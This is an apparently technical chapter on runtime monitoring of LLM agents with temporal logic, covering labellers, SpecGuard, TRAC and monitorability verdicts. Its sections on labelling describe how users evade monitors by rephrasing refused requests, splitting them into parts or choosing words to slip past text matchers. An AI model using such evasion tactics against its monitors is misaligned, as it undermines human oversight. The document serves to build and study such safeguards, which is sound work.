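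But the meaning of a step depends on which events the monitor receives. Ferrando's monitor advances by one step for each attempted tool call and each successful completion. If a developer filtered out the calls that collect diagnostics, an old approval would appear more recent, and the monitor might allow a repair it should block. Measuring the approval's age in clock time avoids this problem, provided the timestamps are accurate.

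### Particular requests and people

First-order temporal logic replaces propositions with predicates such as *refuse(x)*, meaning "the agent refuses request x here", and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). The export rule for all requests at once is

always ∀x (perform(x) → ¬(¬authorize(x) since refuse(x)))

Metric first-order temporal logic also allows time limits, so "since[≤24 h]" in this formula would make each refusal lapse separately.

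A developer can often avoid the quantifier by running a copy of the propositional monitor for each request. Ferrando tested this with incidents instead of requests, using eight attempts to send a report, six of them unsafe. One monitor per incident and a check on the reports' content together blocked all six unsafe attempts and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, the system accepted an approval for incident A as permission to report on incident B.

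Separate copies are not enough for every rule. Suppose two different managers must approve each export:

always ∀x (perform(x) → ∃m ∃k (m ≠ k ∧ once authorize(x,m) ∧ once authorize(x,k)))

Here *m* and *k* are managers. A monitor for one request still has to distinguish two approvals by the same manager from approvals by two different managers. If the list of managers is short and fixed, the developer could define a proposition for each one. If the list can change, the rule needs either the quantifiers or a labeller that compares the names.

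### Totals, rates and probabilities

Aggregation adds operators such as SUM and COUNT, which compute a number from all the events that match a formula. With *refund(u,x,a)* meaning that customer u receives refund number x of amount a, the limit of €500 in 24 hours is

always ∀u (SUM of a over {(x,a) : once[≤24 h] refund(u,x,a)} ≤ 500)

The refund number distinguishes two €50 refunds to the same customer, so they add up to €100 instead of being counted once as the same pair of customer and amount.

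In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. A rate is one count divided by another, and LTL with past operators has no arithmetic, so they recommend metric first-order logic with aggregation or a language for computing on streams of data. They also mention encoding the rule with finitely many cases, which is possible if the window contains, say, the last 20 decisions, but the formula could become very long. To monitor this rate for a support agent, the trace would also have to record which refusals a reviewer later judged mistaken.

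A single trace can't show whether an agent meets a limit on probability. If the chance that an agent leaks personal data must stay below 1 in 10,000, one conversation doesn't show whether the agent complies, whether or not it contains a leak. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can state such limits, but its formulas refer to a model that gives the probability of each step. For an agent, that model has to be estimated from past runs. The system ProbGuard does this to predict when an agent is likely to behave unsafely.

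### Comparing separate conversations

Suppose two users with the same rights ask for the same export in different words, in separate conversations, and the agent refuses one and carries out the other. No formula evaluated on one trace at a time can forbid this inconsistency. An agent that always refuses could produce the first conversation, and an agent that always exports could produce the second. Both of those agents are consistent, so the formula has to accept both traces, and therefore also accepts the agent that produced one of each.

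Such a rule is a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the whole set of traces a system can produce. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, adds quantifiers over traces. If each conversation consists of a single turn, the rule is

∀π ∀π′ ((ask_π ∧ ask_π′) → (refuse_π ↔ refuse_π′))

Here π and π′ are any two traces, *ask* means the user requests this export in any wording, and ↔ means both sides have the same truth value. Each proposition's subscript shows which trace it refers to.

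A company can catch some violations without a new logic by combining all its conversations into one log and checking it against a first-order rule. The rule forbids the agent from refusing one user a request that it grants to another user with the same rights. However, this check covers only the wordings that users have tried.

We need further tests or a proof to find out how the agent would treat an untried paraphrase. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues describe methods that can prove, for some language-processing models, that replacing words with synonyms from a declared list never changes the output. A user can also rewrite the whole sentence, which allows far more variation than such a list covers.

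### What one agent could have known

The formulas for a single conversation assume that its events have one order. When several agents exchange messages with delays, they may receive reports of the same events in different orders. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which a TestRunner tests a change to a program, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer receives a report that the tests passed. A later test fails, but that report is still in transit when the Committer decides. A monitor using a central log ordered by sending time would block the merge because of the later failure, even though the Committer had not yet received the report of it.

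Bollig therefore uses causal order. One event comes before another if a chain of steps leads from the first to the second. Each step goes either from one of an agent's events to that agent's next event or from the sending of a message to its receipt. Two events with no chain between them are unordered, whatever their clock times.

In Causal Past Logic, "previous" and "since" follow the history of a single agent. The logic adds @A(φ), which is true if φ holds at the latest event of agent A that is visible from the current event through such a chain. It also adds @A.x, the value of variable x at that event. The Committer's condition on the tests is

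@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) since status = passed)

A second condition, @TestRunner.candidate = candidate, ensures that the result concerns the version the Committer is about to merge and not an earlier one.

To evaluate these conditions, each agent records how many events it knows about for every agent, and the truth values of the relevant formulas at that agent's latest known event. It attaches this information to every message it sends. The receiver compares counts and copies anything newer than what it has. Bollig proved that the truth value an agent computes this way always matches the logic's definition, and checked the proof in Lean. For the code-review rule, this added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

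The logic allows the merge in Bollig's example even though a test has failed. An export agent that follows the condition @Approvals(¬revoked since approved) could also export records after a manager had revoked the approval, if the revocation had not yet reached the agent. The agent would have acted correctly on the information it had, but the records would still have left the company. To prevent this, the company could have the approval service carry out the exports, so that a single component handles revocations and exports in order.

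Negation also needs care because @A(φ) is false if the current agent has no information about A. For example, "¬@Approvals(revoked)" is true for an agent that has received no information from the approval service. Requiring a visible approval, as the condition above does, is safer.

Bollig also asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write a condition of this kind in three separate runs. In one run, it first put "since" outside the @ operator, which made the condition refer to the wrong agent's history, but it found the mistake through tests it had written. The final version from each run gave the right result on all 27 test histories.

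### One language or several

Ferrando argues that developers should be able to combine monitors built on different formalisms. The incident-response agent needs a temporal monitor for approvals and checkpoints, and a separate check on where its reports go and what they contain. These checks need different information and may produce different kinds of verdict. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, gives each monitor its own view of the events, translates each verdict into a common form such as "permit" or "reject", and then uses a shared policy to decide whether to allow the action.

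In the main experiment, seven scripted sequences of actions contained 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. The temporal monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, one to send a report to an unapproved destination and one to send a report containing a secret that its classifier had labelled harmless. The content monitor alone also let two through, one for a repair without approval and one for a repair with an outdated approval. Together, the two monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and no safe ones.

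This is good evidence for giving the system a second source of information, but weaker evidence for giving it a second logic. The content monitor was a short program that compared the destination with a list and searched the report for a fixed piece of text. A labeller could perform the same two tests and pass the results to the temporal monitor as propositions:

always(report → (allowed_destination ∧ ¬contains_key))

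The temporal monitor failed on those two requests because it received no destination and a wrong label, and changing the logic can't restore information the monitor never received. This fits a general condition proved by Ferrando, that a monitor can give exact verdicts only if all histories that give it the same input require the same verdict.

One argument for a single simple language is that many of the rules in this section reduce to LTL once the labeller supplies a suitable proposition, such as *odd*, *expired* or *over_limit*. Xiao and colleagues' counters work this way. Lamport likewise holds in *Temporal Logic* that "always" is approximately enough for writing specifications if one enriches the basic formulas it applies to. A small language also gives people fewer operators to confuse, and Greenman and colleagues found that people already make many mistakes with the standard ones.

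The drawback is that part of the rule moves into the labeller's code. Someone who reads "always ¬over_limit" can't tell whether the limit covers a day or a session, or whether failed refunds count. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues made a similar objection to rules written by hand in ordinary code. The formula with SUM at least includes the period and the amount, so an auditor can see them. And if the labeller has access to only one conversation, none of its propositions can show that the agent answered a paraphrased question differently in another.

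For the export rule, LTL with past operators and a separate monitor for each request seems sufficient, perhaps with a timer for approvals that lapse. Aggregation is worth its complexity for a company with many rules about totals over different periods, and causal order matters once several agents act on messages that can arrive late. A company that starts with the simple language can switch to another later. In Ferrando's design, replacing a monitor doesn't change any decisions as long as the new one sends the policy the same responses, including any timeouts and errors.

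## Turning messages into propositions

To check the formulas for the export rule, we must already know in which turns the agent refused, received an authorization or exported the records. The labeller has to determine this, which is often harder than checking the formula. According to Kekatos and colleagues' survey of fact-checking, a runtime monitor typically fails by correctly evaluating a trace that leaves out the event that mattered.

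The difficulty of labelling a message depends mostly on what the labeller has to read. A short program can usually label a tool call, because its format is fixed. A refusal is usually written in prose, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply is a refusal.

### Labels from tool calls

A program can label *perform* by checking whether the agent has called *export_records* with the right customer number. Many published rules concern actions of this kind. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of violations: an agent reads sensitive data before authenticating the user, or it sends a refund to an unauthorized payment method.

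Some rules also depend on where an argument came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, study agents that write out their plan as a short Python program before running it. One of their rules is that the agent may send direct messages only to trusted recipients:

always(send_message → recipient_trusted)

A program determines *recipient_trusted* by following each value through the plan. Text written into the plan itself is trusted. The output of an outside tool is untrusted, and anything a model has extracted from such output ranks lower still. A value computed from several others gets the lowest rank among them. In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, has a model extract Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. The address has the lowest of the three ranks, so *recipient_trusted* is false, even though the address may well be Bob's real one. The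 researchers accept that their cautious labels will block some safe plans.

A fixed list of propositions also prevents formulas from using propositions that no labeller supplies. Nikolaou and colleagues gave models such a list and asked them to write formulas directly. GPT-4.1 nano used unlisted names in 419 of 655 outputs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in one of 554. In the researchers' own system, the model only fills in templates, and ordinary code rejects unknown names.

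Even with tool calls, the developer must decide whether *perform* becomes true when the agent requests the export or when the tool reports success. An enforcer has to use the request, since it must act before the export happens. The agent might also get the same data another way, such as by querying the database and emailing the result. A labeller that recognizes only *export_records* would miss this.

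### Did the agent refuse?

An agent that refuses a request usually makes no tool call, so the labeller must rely on the reply alone. Here are five possible replies to the request for another customer's records.

| Reply | *refuse* | *perform* |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't share another customer's records." | true | false |
| "I can't export the full file, but her last three orders were …" | unclear | unclear |
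| "Your account manager can help you with that." | unclear | false |
| "The export tool isn't responding right now." | unclear | false |
| "Which customer do you mean?" | false | false |

The reply about the last three orders partly complies with the request. A labeller that looks for phrases such as "I can't" would set only *refuse*, and the monitor would report no violation although the agent has disclosed part of the records. If the labeller sets both propositions, the monitor reports a breach in that turn under both versions of the export rule. This seems right if the rule is meant to protect the records, but it requires a labeller that also checks what follows the apology. SpecGuard, the system for detecting attacks spread over several turns, has separate propositions for partial assistance and for an effective refusal, which is a reply that withholds what the user asked for.

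The replies about the account manager and the broken tool contain no explicit refusal. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) test agents with a simulated attacker who adapts to their replies. One judge decides whether a reply is a refusal. If it isn't, a second judge decides whether the agent has completed the current step. The refusal judge also counts implicit refusals, such as a statement that the agent can't analyse a recording because its tools are limited.

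That definition suits an attacker, who needs to know when to try something else. Under the export rule, however, a temporary outage would create a standing refusal. Once the tool worked again, the agent would need a manager's approval for an export that nobody had decided against. For this rule, *refuse* should mean that the agent has decided not to carry out the request, and the labeller has to distinguish this from being unable to. The referral to an account manager could be either a polite refusal or the normal procedure, so the operator has to specify which it is.

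A company could avoid some of this by requiring the agent to record each refusal with a tool call that contains the request and the reason. The labeller would then read a structured record. But the agent can still refuse in prose without making the call, so the company would want to check the prose too, at least in a sample of conversations.

### Is it the same request?

The export rule applies to one request, so the labeller must also recognize when a later message repeats that request. "Export the records of customer 4417" and "Can you send me her file after all?" may be the same request, but understanding the second requires the earlier conversation.

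One approach is to translate messages into a standard wording before comparing them. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes a toolkit that does this translation to guide dialogue. A language model, prompted with examples similar to the user's message, turns the message into a short "canonical form", and the system follows the dialogue flow for that form if a developer has written one. A labeller for the export rule could give both of the messages above the form "export customer records", but it would also have to work out whom "her" refers to and add the customer number.

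SpecGuard uses a coarser test, linking a follow-up message to an earlier harmful objective if that objective is still active and both belong to the same risk family, such as privacy or financial crime. Under the export rule, this test would link a request for one customer's records to a refusal about another's, since both concern privacy. Treating every new wording as a new request is the opposite error, and would let a user get around a refusal by rephrasing.

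Users can also split a request into parts. Talokar and colleagues' simulated attacker breaks a harmful task into smaller steps and presents them as the work of a harmless persona. If a user asks for a customer's address, then her orders, then her payment history, no single message has the same canonical form as the refused export. To catch this, the labeller would have to track which data the agent has already disclosed.

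### SpecGuard's fifteen propositions

Li and colleagues designed SpecGuard to detect conversations in which a user gradually talks a model into giving harmful help. Each position in its trace is one user message and the reply. The labeller marks each of 15 propositions true or false at each position.

| Subject | Propositions |
|---|---|
| History | the conversation concerns a harmful objective; an earlier turn established the objective |
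| User's message | states a harmful objective; asks for steps or instructions; uses an evasion tactic; asks to continue; makes the request more specific or committed; refers back to an earlier objective |
| Reply | has substantive content; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; enables action; has harmful content aimed at a target; helps partially; effectively refuses |

A candidate proposition had to meet four conditions. The labeller had to be able to decide it from the conversation so far. It had to distinguish at least one pair of similar conversations that differed in safety. It had to be usable in several formulas. Finally, it had to describe an observation rather than a verdict, which ruled out 11 candidates, including "the response is unsafe" and "the agent delivered harmful content". A formula containing such a proposition would only repeat the judgement of the classifier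 that produced the label.

The labeller uses 52 text matchers rather than a language model. The matchers are word lists, patterns and checks for features such as numbered steps, in Chinese and English. Further rules combine the matches. For example, the labeller counts a reply as detailed help only if it finds vocabulary from a dangerous subject, a sign of instructions, and a quantity, parameter or piece of code close together, with no effective refusal. Every proposition keeps a link to the text behind it, so a reviewer who disagrees with an alarm can see which words caused it.

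To test the ban on verdicts, the banned propositions were added to 5,000 random traces. No alarm changed, because the labeller discards them. However, some permitted propositions are close to verdicts. If the matchers detect a harmful artifact in a reply, that alone makes both "has substantive content" and "enables action" true. If they detect that the user asked how to make something illicit, both "states a harmful objective" and "asks for steps or instructions" become true. Those two findings are enough for an alarm if there is no refusal. Labelling therefore still involves judging what is harmful, but through smaller questions that a reviewer can check one at a time.

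### Ten forbidden patterns

SpecGuard's ten formulas describe forbidden patterns, so it raises an alarm when a formula becomes true. The export rule works the other way round and is broken when its formula is false. Several formulas share an abbreviation, called *detailed_help* here:

substantive ∧ (procedural ∨ method ∨ enabling ∨ targeted) ∧ ¬effective_refusal

Of the ten formulas, four concern a single turn and six concern two consecutive turns. One of the single-turn formulas matches when the user states a harmful objective and asks for steps, and the reply gives procedural detail without an effective refusal.

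| In one turn | In the next turn, together with *detailed_help* |
|---|---|
| User states a harmful objective | User asks to continue |
| User states a harmful objective | User makes the request more specific or committed |
| Reply effectively refuses | User asks to continue or refers back to the objective |
| Reply helps partially | User asks to continue or makes the request more specific or committed |
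| Labeller links the conversation to an earlier objective | User asks to continue or refers back to it |
| Reply gives *detailed_help* in a harmful context | The context is still harmful |

A small automaton checks each formula. For a single-turn formula, it needs two states, "searching" and "found". It moves to "found" when a turn matches and stays there, because later turns can't undo the match. A two-turn formula also needs a "pending" state, which means the previous turn matched the first half. From "pending", the automaton moves to "found" if the current turn matches the second half, stays in "pending" if it matches only the first half, and otherwise returns to "searching".

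The pattern that starts with a refusal is the closest to the export rule:

eventually(effective_refusal ∧ next((continue ∨ refer_back) ∧ detailed_help))

On the violating conversation, the formula's automaton moves to "pending" when the agent refuses in turn 1, but returns to "searching" after the unrelated message in turn 2. The formula therefore raises no alarm when the agent exports the records in turn 4, even if we count the export as detailed help. It also has no exception for approvals, so it would match if a manager approved the export immediately after the refusal and the agent complied in the next turn. That is reasonable for the harmful content SpecGuard targets, which no manager can authorize.

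None of the ten formulas reaches past the next turn, so SpecGuard relies on the labeller to track earlier turns. The two propositions about history can be true because of something the user said many turns ago, as long as the labeller treats the objective as active. This keeps the automata tiny, but the formulas don't show when an old objective stops counting. To catch the violating conversation, a developer would have to add a history proposition for a standing refusal, or express the history in the formula with the "since" operator.

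### SpecGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations with 48,933 turns. Positive conversations are those the benchmark marks as violations or attacks. In the table, recall is the share of positive conversations that SpecGuard flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the others that it flagged. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1.

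| Benchmark | Conversations | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | F1 with single-turn rules only | Best other guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.899 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.717 |

The two-turn formulas find attacks that the single-turn ones miss. They added 25 correct alarms on the Chinese benchmark, 172 on the English one and 184 on SafeMTData, along with 1, 14 and 5 false alarms respectively. Both versions used the same labels, so the gain comes from the formulas.

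SpecGuard's single-turn formulas alone produce most of its lead over the other guards. On the English benchmark, they scored 0.899, compared with 0.652 for the best of the others. The labeller and the choice of propositions probably account for much of this difference. Conversation history may also contribute, because one single-turn formula uses the proposition that the conversation concerns a harmful objective.

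The comparison also put the other guards at a disadvantage. They were four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each judged every turn separately and raised an alarm if it flagged any turn. A guard that reads the whole conversation would be a stronger baseline. The published F1 scores for SafeDream, a detector that builds up a safety estimate over the turns, are 0.901 on SafeDialBench and 0.904 on SafeMTData. SpecGuard's scores are higher, but the two teams used different test procedures.

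The benchmarks also define positives differently. SafeDialBench counts a conversation as positive if the model gave a harmful response, while SafeMTData counts every complete attack, even if it ends in a refusal. Each of SpecGuard's formulas requires the model to have given substantive help, so some of its "misses" on SafeMTData may be conversations in which the model behaved well.

On the English benchmark, SpecGuard flagged about 175 of the 1,634 negative conversations. As a live filter, it would have withheld a reply in each of them. That is a lot for a company whose users are mostly harmless, although ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer alarms than a safety benchmark. The system runs quickly, averaging 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor.

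These scores cover the whole system, and the researchers don't report how often each proposition is labelled correctly. They prove that the automata implement the formulas exactly, but state that this holds only once the labels exist. They also didn't test attackers who know the text matchers and choose their words accordingly. They acknowledge that publishing the formulas could help such attackers, and a labeller built from word lists seems particularly vulnerable.

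### TemporalGuard

Nikolaou and colleagues describe TemporalGuard (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) as a system that uses a past-time temporal logic to enforce constraints on a conversation up to the moment of the check. They compare its "semantic grounding" step, which extracts formulas, with their own method of deriving rules from a user's prompt. This second-hand description is brief and doesn't include test results or labelling accuracy.

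Such a system can label a draft reply, evaluate the past version of the export rule and decide whether to send it. If its logic includes "since", as past-time logics normally do, the system could catch the violating conversation without a history proposition. Its labeller would still have to recognize the refusal in turn 1 and connect the export in turn 4 to that refusal.

### TRAC and language-model judges

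Alamdari and colleagues use a language model as the labeller in their system TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). After each step, the model labels each proposition true or false. An ordinary program then does the temporal reasoning through formula progression, which rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

The labeller is a function of the whole history up to the current step. A labeller that saw only the latest message could not connect "send me her file after all" with a particular customer. The labeller can use any method, including a classifier, a unit test or human feedback.

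TRAC is provably sound. If it reports a violation, no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The proof assumes a labeller that assigns every relevant proposition and no wrong ones. With a real labeller, the verdict is correct for the labels but may be wrong about the conversation.

The evaluation used three simulated environments, with several language models acting as agents. The agents received the rules along with the task but sometimes broke the rules.

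| Environment | Task in the auditing test | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, from a planning competition | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld, a text game | Prepare a meal | After taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| ScienceWorld, a text-based science lab | Take a measurement with a thermometer | After opening a door, go through it in the next step |

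In the auditing test, TRAC and several language-model judges had to find the violations in the same logs. One kind of judge received the log and the rules in English. Another also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received the examples plus the correct propositions for every step. The results are F1 scores over 40 runs.

TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges. The smallest labeller was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores. This suggests that they had trouble combining events over time, and that recognizing individual events was not their main problem.

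The test favours TRAC somewhat. The right answers came from running TRAC itself with exact labels, so TRAC could only make labelling errors. A judge could also lose points by reading the English rule differently from the person who translated it into a formula. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better, especially if they could write and run a program to check the log.

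TRAC's labellers also had an easier job than a labeller of refusals would, because their labels describe simple actions, such as picking up a knife, and none requires deciding whether a polite reply amounts to a refusal. In ScienceWorld, all six models tested got at least 98% of the labels right. In TextWorld, the small Qwen model got 87% right and the others at least 98%.

In the Trucks environment, accuracy was only 77% to 79%, and larger models did no better than the small one. A likely reason is that some rules depend on the state of the truck. For example, an agent may load a package into an area only if that area is free, but the text of the loading action doesn't show whether it is. If this is the reason, the labeller needs a better record of earlier events, and a stronger model would not help much.

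Errors also add up over a conversation. The export rule has three propositions, so a 20-turn conversation requires 60 labels. If each label is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Many errors would not change the verdict, and most turns are easy to label because nothing relevant happens in them. But a single false *refuse* can change the verdict on every later turn until an authorization arrives.

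### Why judges get worse

In their tests on artificial traces, Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between two events, the number of rules and the amount of detail in each step. Each step described an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, chosen at random so that a model could not predict the next step from what usually happens.

To test the effect of the number of rules, the researchers kept the trace length fixed and asked the models about 1 to 20 rules at once. Each rule had an even chance of being satisfied. The smaller models became less accurate as the number of rules grew, even when each rule only required one event to follow another. The frontier models also became less accurate when each rule was complex, with repeated branches that allowed 16 different sequences of events.

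In the test of detail, each step described several entities, only some of which mattered to the rule. The results were similar. Smaller models became less accurate on the simple rule, while frontier models stayed accurate on it but became less accurate on the complex one. Stating the rule in informal English, precise English, or precise English with the formula made little difference, and none of these was reliably better across models and rules.

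TRAC was not run on these traces, because with correct labels it makes no mistakes. Adding a rule to a monitor means evaluating one more formula, which doesn't make the existing ones less accurate. But the rule can require new propositions, and a labeller that has to decide many propositions at once might become less accurate, in the same way as a judge does. A company with 20 rules would do well to build them from a small set of shared propositions and measure the labeller's accuracy on each one.

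### Predicting violations

An extended version of TRAC tries to predict violations and prevent them. From the current point, it has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, labels each one and checks it against the rule. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that break the rule within the next three steps. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

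- *Resampling* generates five possible outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Prompting* adds the part of the rule that the agent still has to satisfy, in English, and asks it to double-check.
- *Substitution* takes the next output from a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules and none to do the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each of the three methods 40 times in each environment, with models capable enough to do the tasks but not so capable that they rarely broke a rule. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced the violation rate. The agents did about as well on their tasks as without intervention.

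The best method varied, so a company would have to test all three on its own agent to know which to install. None of them guarantees compliance, because each replaces one output of a language model with another.

Prediction would also be harder in a conversation than in these environments, where the researchers could sample several steps of the agent's behaviour without new input. A support agent's next three turns depend on what the user writes, so the system would have to predict the user's messages as well. After turn 2 of the violating conversation, for example, it would have to predict that the user was about to claim a manager's approval.

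## What can be decided before a conversation ends

Even if the labeller makes no mistakes, a monitor has only the beginning of a trace, and the conversation could continue in many ways. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), therefore use three verdicts. For a rule φ and a finite trace u, the verdict is

*violated* if every infinite continuation of u breaks φ,

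*satisfied* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,

*undecided* otherwise.

Researchers call a trace with the verdict "violated" a bad prefix and one with the verdict "satisfied" a good prefix. Both verdicts are final because every continuation of a longer trace is also a continuation of the shorter trace it extends.

The rule "¬disclose weak-until identify", which forbids disclosing a balance before identifying the customer, can receive all three verdicts. It is violated if the agent discloses a balance first, satisfied if the agent identifies the customer first, and undecided until one of these happens. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report "true" both when the agent has identified the customer and when it could still break the rule. Bauer and colleagues make this argument with a similar rule about the start-up of a C++ program. They hold that a tester needs to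 know whether a rule is settled or could still be broken.

### Three rules and their verdicts

During a conversation, the monitor can detect that the agent has violated the running rule, but it can never confirm that the agent will keep following it. On the violating conversation, the monitor reports "undecided" after turns 1 to 3 and "violated" after turn 4. On the compliant conversation, it reports "undecided" after each of the six turns. It would keep doing so however long the agent complied, because the agent could still refuse the export in a later turn and then carry it out.

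Now consider the rule that every request for a human is eventually met. With *ask* for the user's request and *join* for a human taking over, it is

always(ask → eventually join)

The rule that the agent must eventually answer every user question is a liveness property, so no finite trace can violate it. No finite trace can permanently satisfy it either, since the user may ask again and never get an answer. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves this for any rule of the same form and concludes that no monitor that relies on permanent verdicts will ever be useful for such a rule. One of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, has this form if it covers every invoice. Their monitor would then always return "undecided" for the invoice rule under the three-valued semantics they adopt.

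A limit of three turns solves the problem:

always(ask → (join ∨ next(join ∨ next(join ∨ next join))))

If the user asks in turn 4 and nobody has joined by the end of turn 7, the rule is violated. Like the running rule, it is now a safety property, and what has happened so far in a conversation can never guarantee that the rule will continue to hold.

Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a final verdict. The running rule meets this condition because a breach always remains possible. The three-turn rule also meets it, but the rule with "eventually" does not.

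Researchers usually credit this definition to Pnueli and Zaks (2006). However, *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) argues that the two seem to have meant something weaker, namely that at least one finite trace leads to a verdict. The following rule shows the difference:

(next disclose) ∨ always(ask → eventually join)

Here *disclose* means that the agent says it is an AI. If it does so in turn 2, the rule is satisfied. Otherwise, the outcome depends only on the second half of the rule, which no later turn can settle. The rule is therefore monitorable in the weaker sense but not in the stricter one. The stricter sense is more useful to an operator because it guarantees that continued monitoring could still reach a verdict.

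Rules that can't be monitored are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL specifications from a collection of real ones. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and returned "undecided" whatever happened. The other 54 were monitorable. A developer can test for this before installing a rule. A program can decide whether a formula is monitorable, although the computation needed in the worst case rises steeply with the formula's length (Bollig, *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes, 2026).

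Monitorable rules also include some that are not safety properties. Suppose the agent must either identify the customer at some point or discuss only public information throughout:

eventually identify ∨ always public

This rule is monitorable because, after any finite trace, the agent can still satisfy it by identifying the customer. For the same reason, a monitor can never report a violation, even after the agent has discussed private information. If the monitor returned "undecided" forever, the agent might have kept the rule or broken it. With the running rule, by contrast, "undecided" forever would mean that the agent had kept it, because every violation can be detected at some turn.

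### One verdict for the conversation or one for each turn

Once the export rule is violated, the verdict can't change, so the monitor reports nothing new if the agent exports the records a second time without approval. In *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues study recurrent monitoring, where the monitor instead gives a new verdict for each turn. This suits formulas with only past operators, such as the past version of the export rule without its outer "always".

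Suppose the violating conversation continues with an approval in turn 5 and another export in turn 6. The recurrent monitor outputs false in turn 4 and true in turns 5 and 6, so an operator can see that the only breach was in turn 4.

Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant of TRAC that resets a rule after a violation, partly because a labelling error could otherwise leave the rule permanently violated. Resetting a rule like the export rule needs care, because if a developer simply restarted its future version after turn 4, the monitor would lose the refusal from turn 1 and miss a second unapproved export in turn 5.

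Kallwies and colleagues also show how to compute the smallest and largest number of steps before a chosen outcome. For a breach of the export rule, the smallest number is one while a refusal stands, because the agent might export in the next turn. When no refusal stands, the smallest number is two if the agent never refuses and exports in the same turn. There is no largest number, because the agent may never break the rule.

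### When the conversation closes

Once a conversation has ended, the finite-trace semantics introduced with LTLf makes every formula true or false. The running rule is true for the compliant conversation. The rule about reaching a human is true if someone joined in the same turn as the user's last request or later. Kallwies and colleagues consider two truth values adequate for runs that have terminated. Amjad and colleagues object to using them while a system is still running, because the observation has stopped but the behaviour has not.

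It's often hard to tell whether a conversation has ended. Suppose a user asks for a human at 17:55 and closes the window, and an employee replies in the same thread the next morning. The rule that every request for a human eventually gets a reply from one is false if the monitor treats the closed window as the end, but true if it waits until morning. The operator therefore has to define what ends a conversation, such as 24 hours of silence or an employee marking the ticket as resolved.

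If the software records the close as an event, the operator can also write a rule about it:

always(closed → ¬(¬join since ask))

The ticket may not close while a request for a human is open. This rule has the same form as the past version of the export rule, with *ask*, *join* and *closed* in place of *refuse*, *authorize* and *perform*. It is a safety property, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as somebody closes the ticket too early. The rule doesn't help a user whose ticket stays open forever, so the company would also want a time limit.

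### Provisional verdicts

A company may want some indication of whether an unfinished conversation is following a rule, even if the rule can't be monitored. For this purpose, Bauer and colleagues proposed a semantics with four verdicts, which keeps "violated" and "satisfied" but splits "undecided" in two. An undecided formula is "presumably true" if ending the conversation now would make it true, and "presumably false" if ending it now would make it false. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls these values "currently true" and "currently false", which makes it clearer that they can change.

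The table applies the two rules about reaching a human to one conversation.

| Turn | Propositions | Within three turns (three verdicts) | Eventually (three verdicts) | Eventually (four verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ask | undecided | undecided | presumably false |
| 2 | none | undecided | undecided | presumably false |
| 3 | join | undecided | undecided | presumably true |
| 4 | ask | undecided | undecided | presumably false |
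| 5 | none | undecided | undecided | presumably false |
| 6 | none | undecided | undecided | presumably false |
| 7 | none | **violated** | undecided | presumably false |

The last column shows whether someone is still waiting for a human, which is enough to list the open requests but not to show that the agent has done anything wrong.

The fourth verdict adds nothing for the running rule. The rule is always presumably true until a breach occurs, so an operator can read "undecided" as "presumably true". Amjad and colleagues make this point about safety properties in general. The three-turn rule is an exception because "next" here requires a next turn to exist. While a request is open, the formula would be false if the conversation ended now, so the four-valued verdict is "presumably false" even though the agent still has time to comply.

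Provisional verdicts can also be misleading. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off and a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The verdict depends only on whether the light is on at the last observation. Similarly, if an agent includes contact details in every second reply, the verdict on "always eventually contact" changes every turn, although the agent's behaviour follows the same pattern.

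### Events the monitor does not receive

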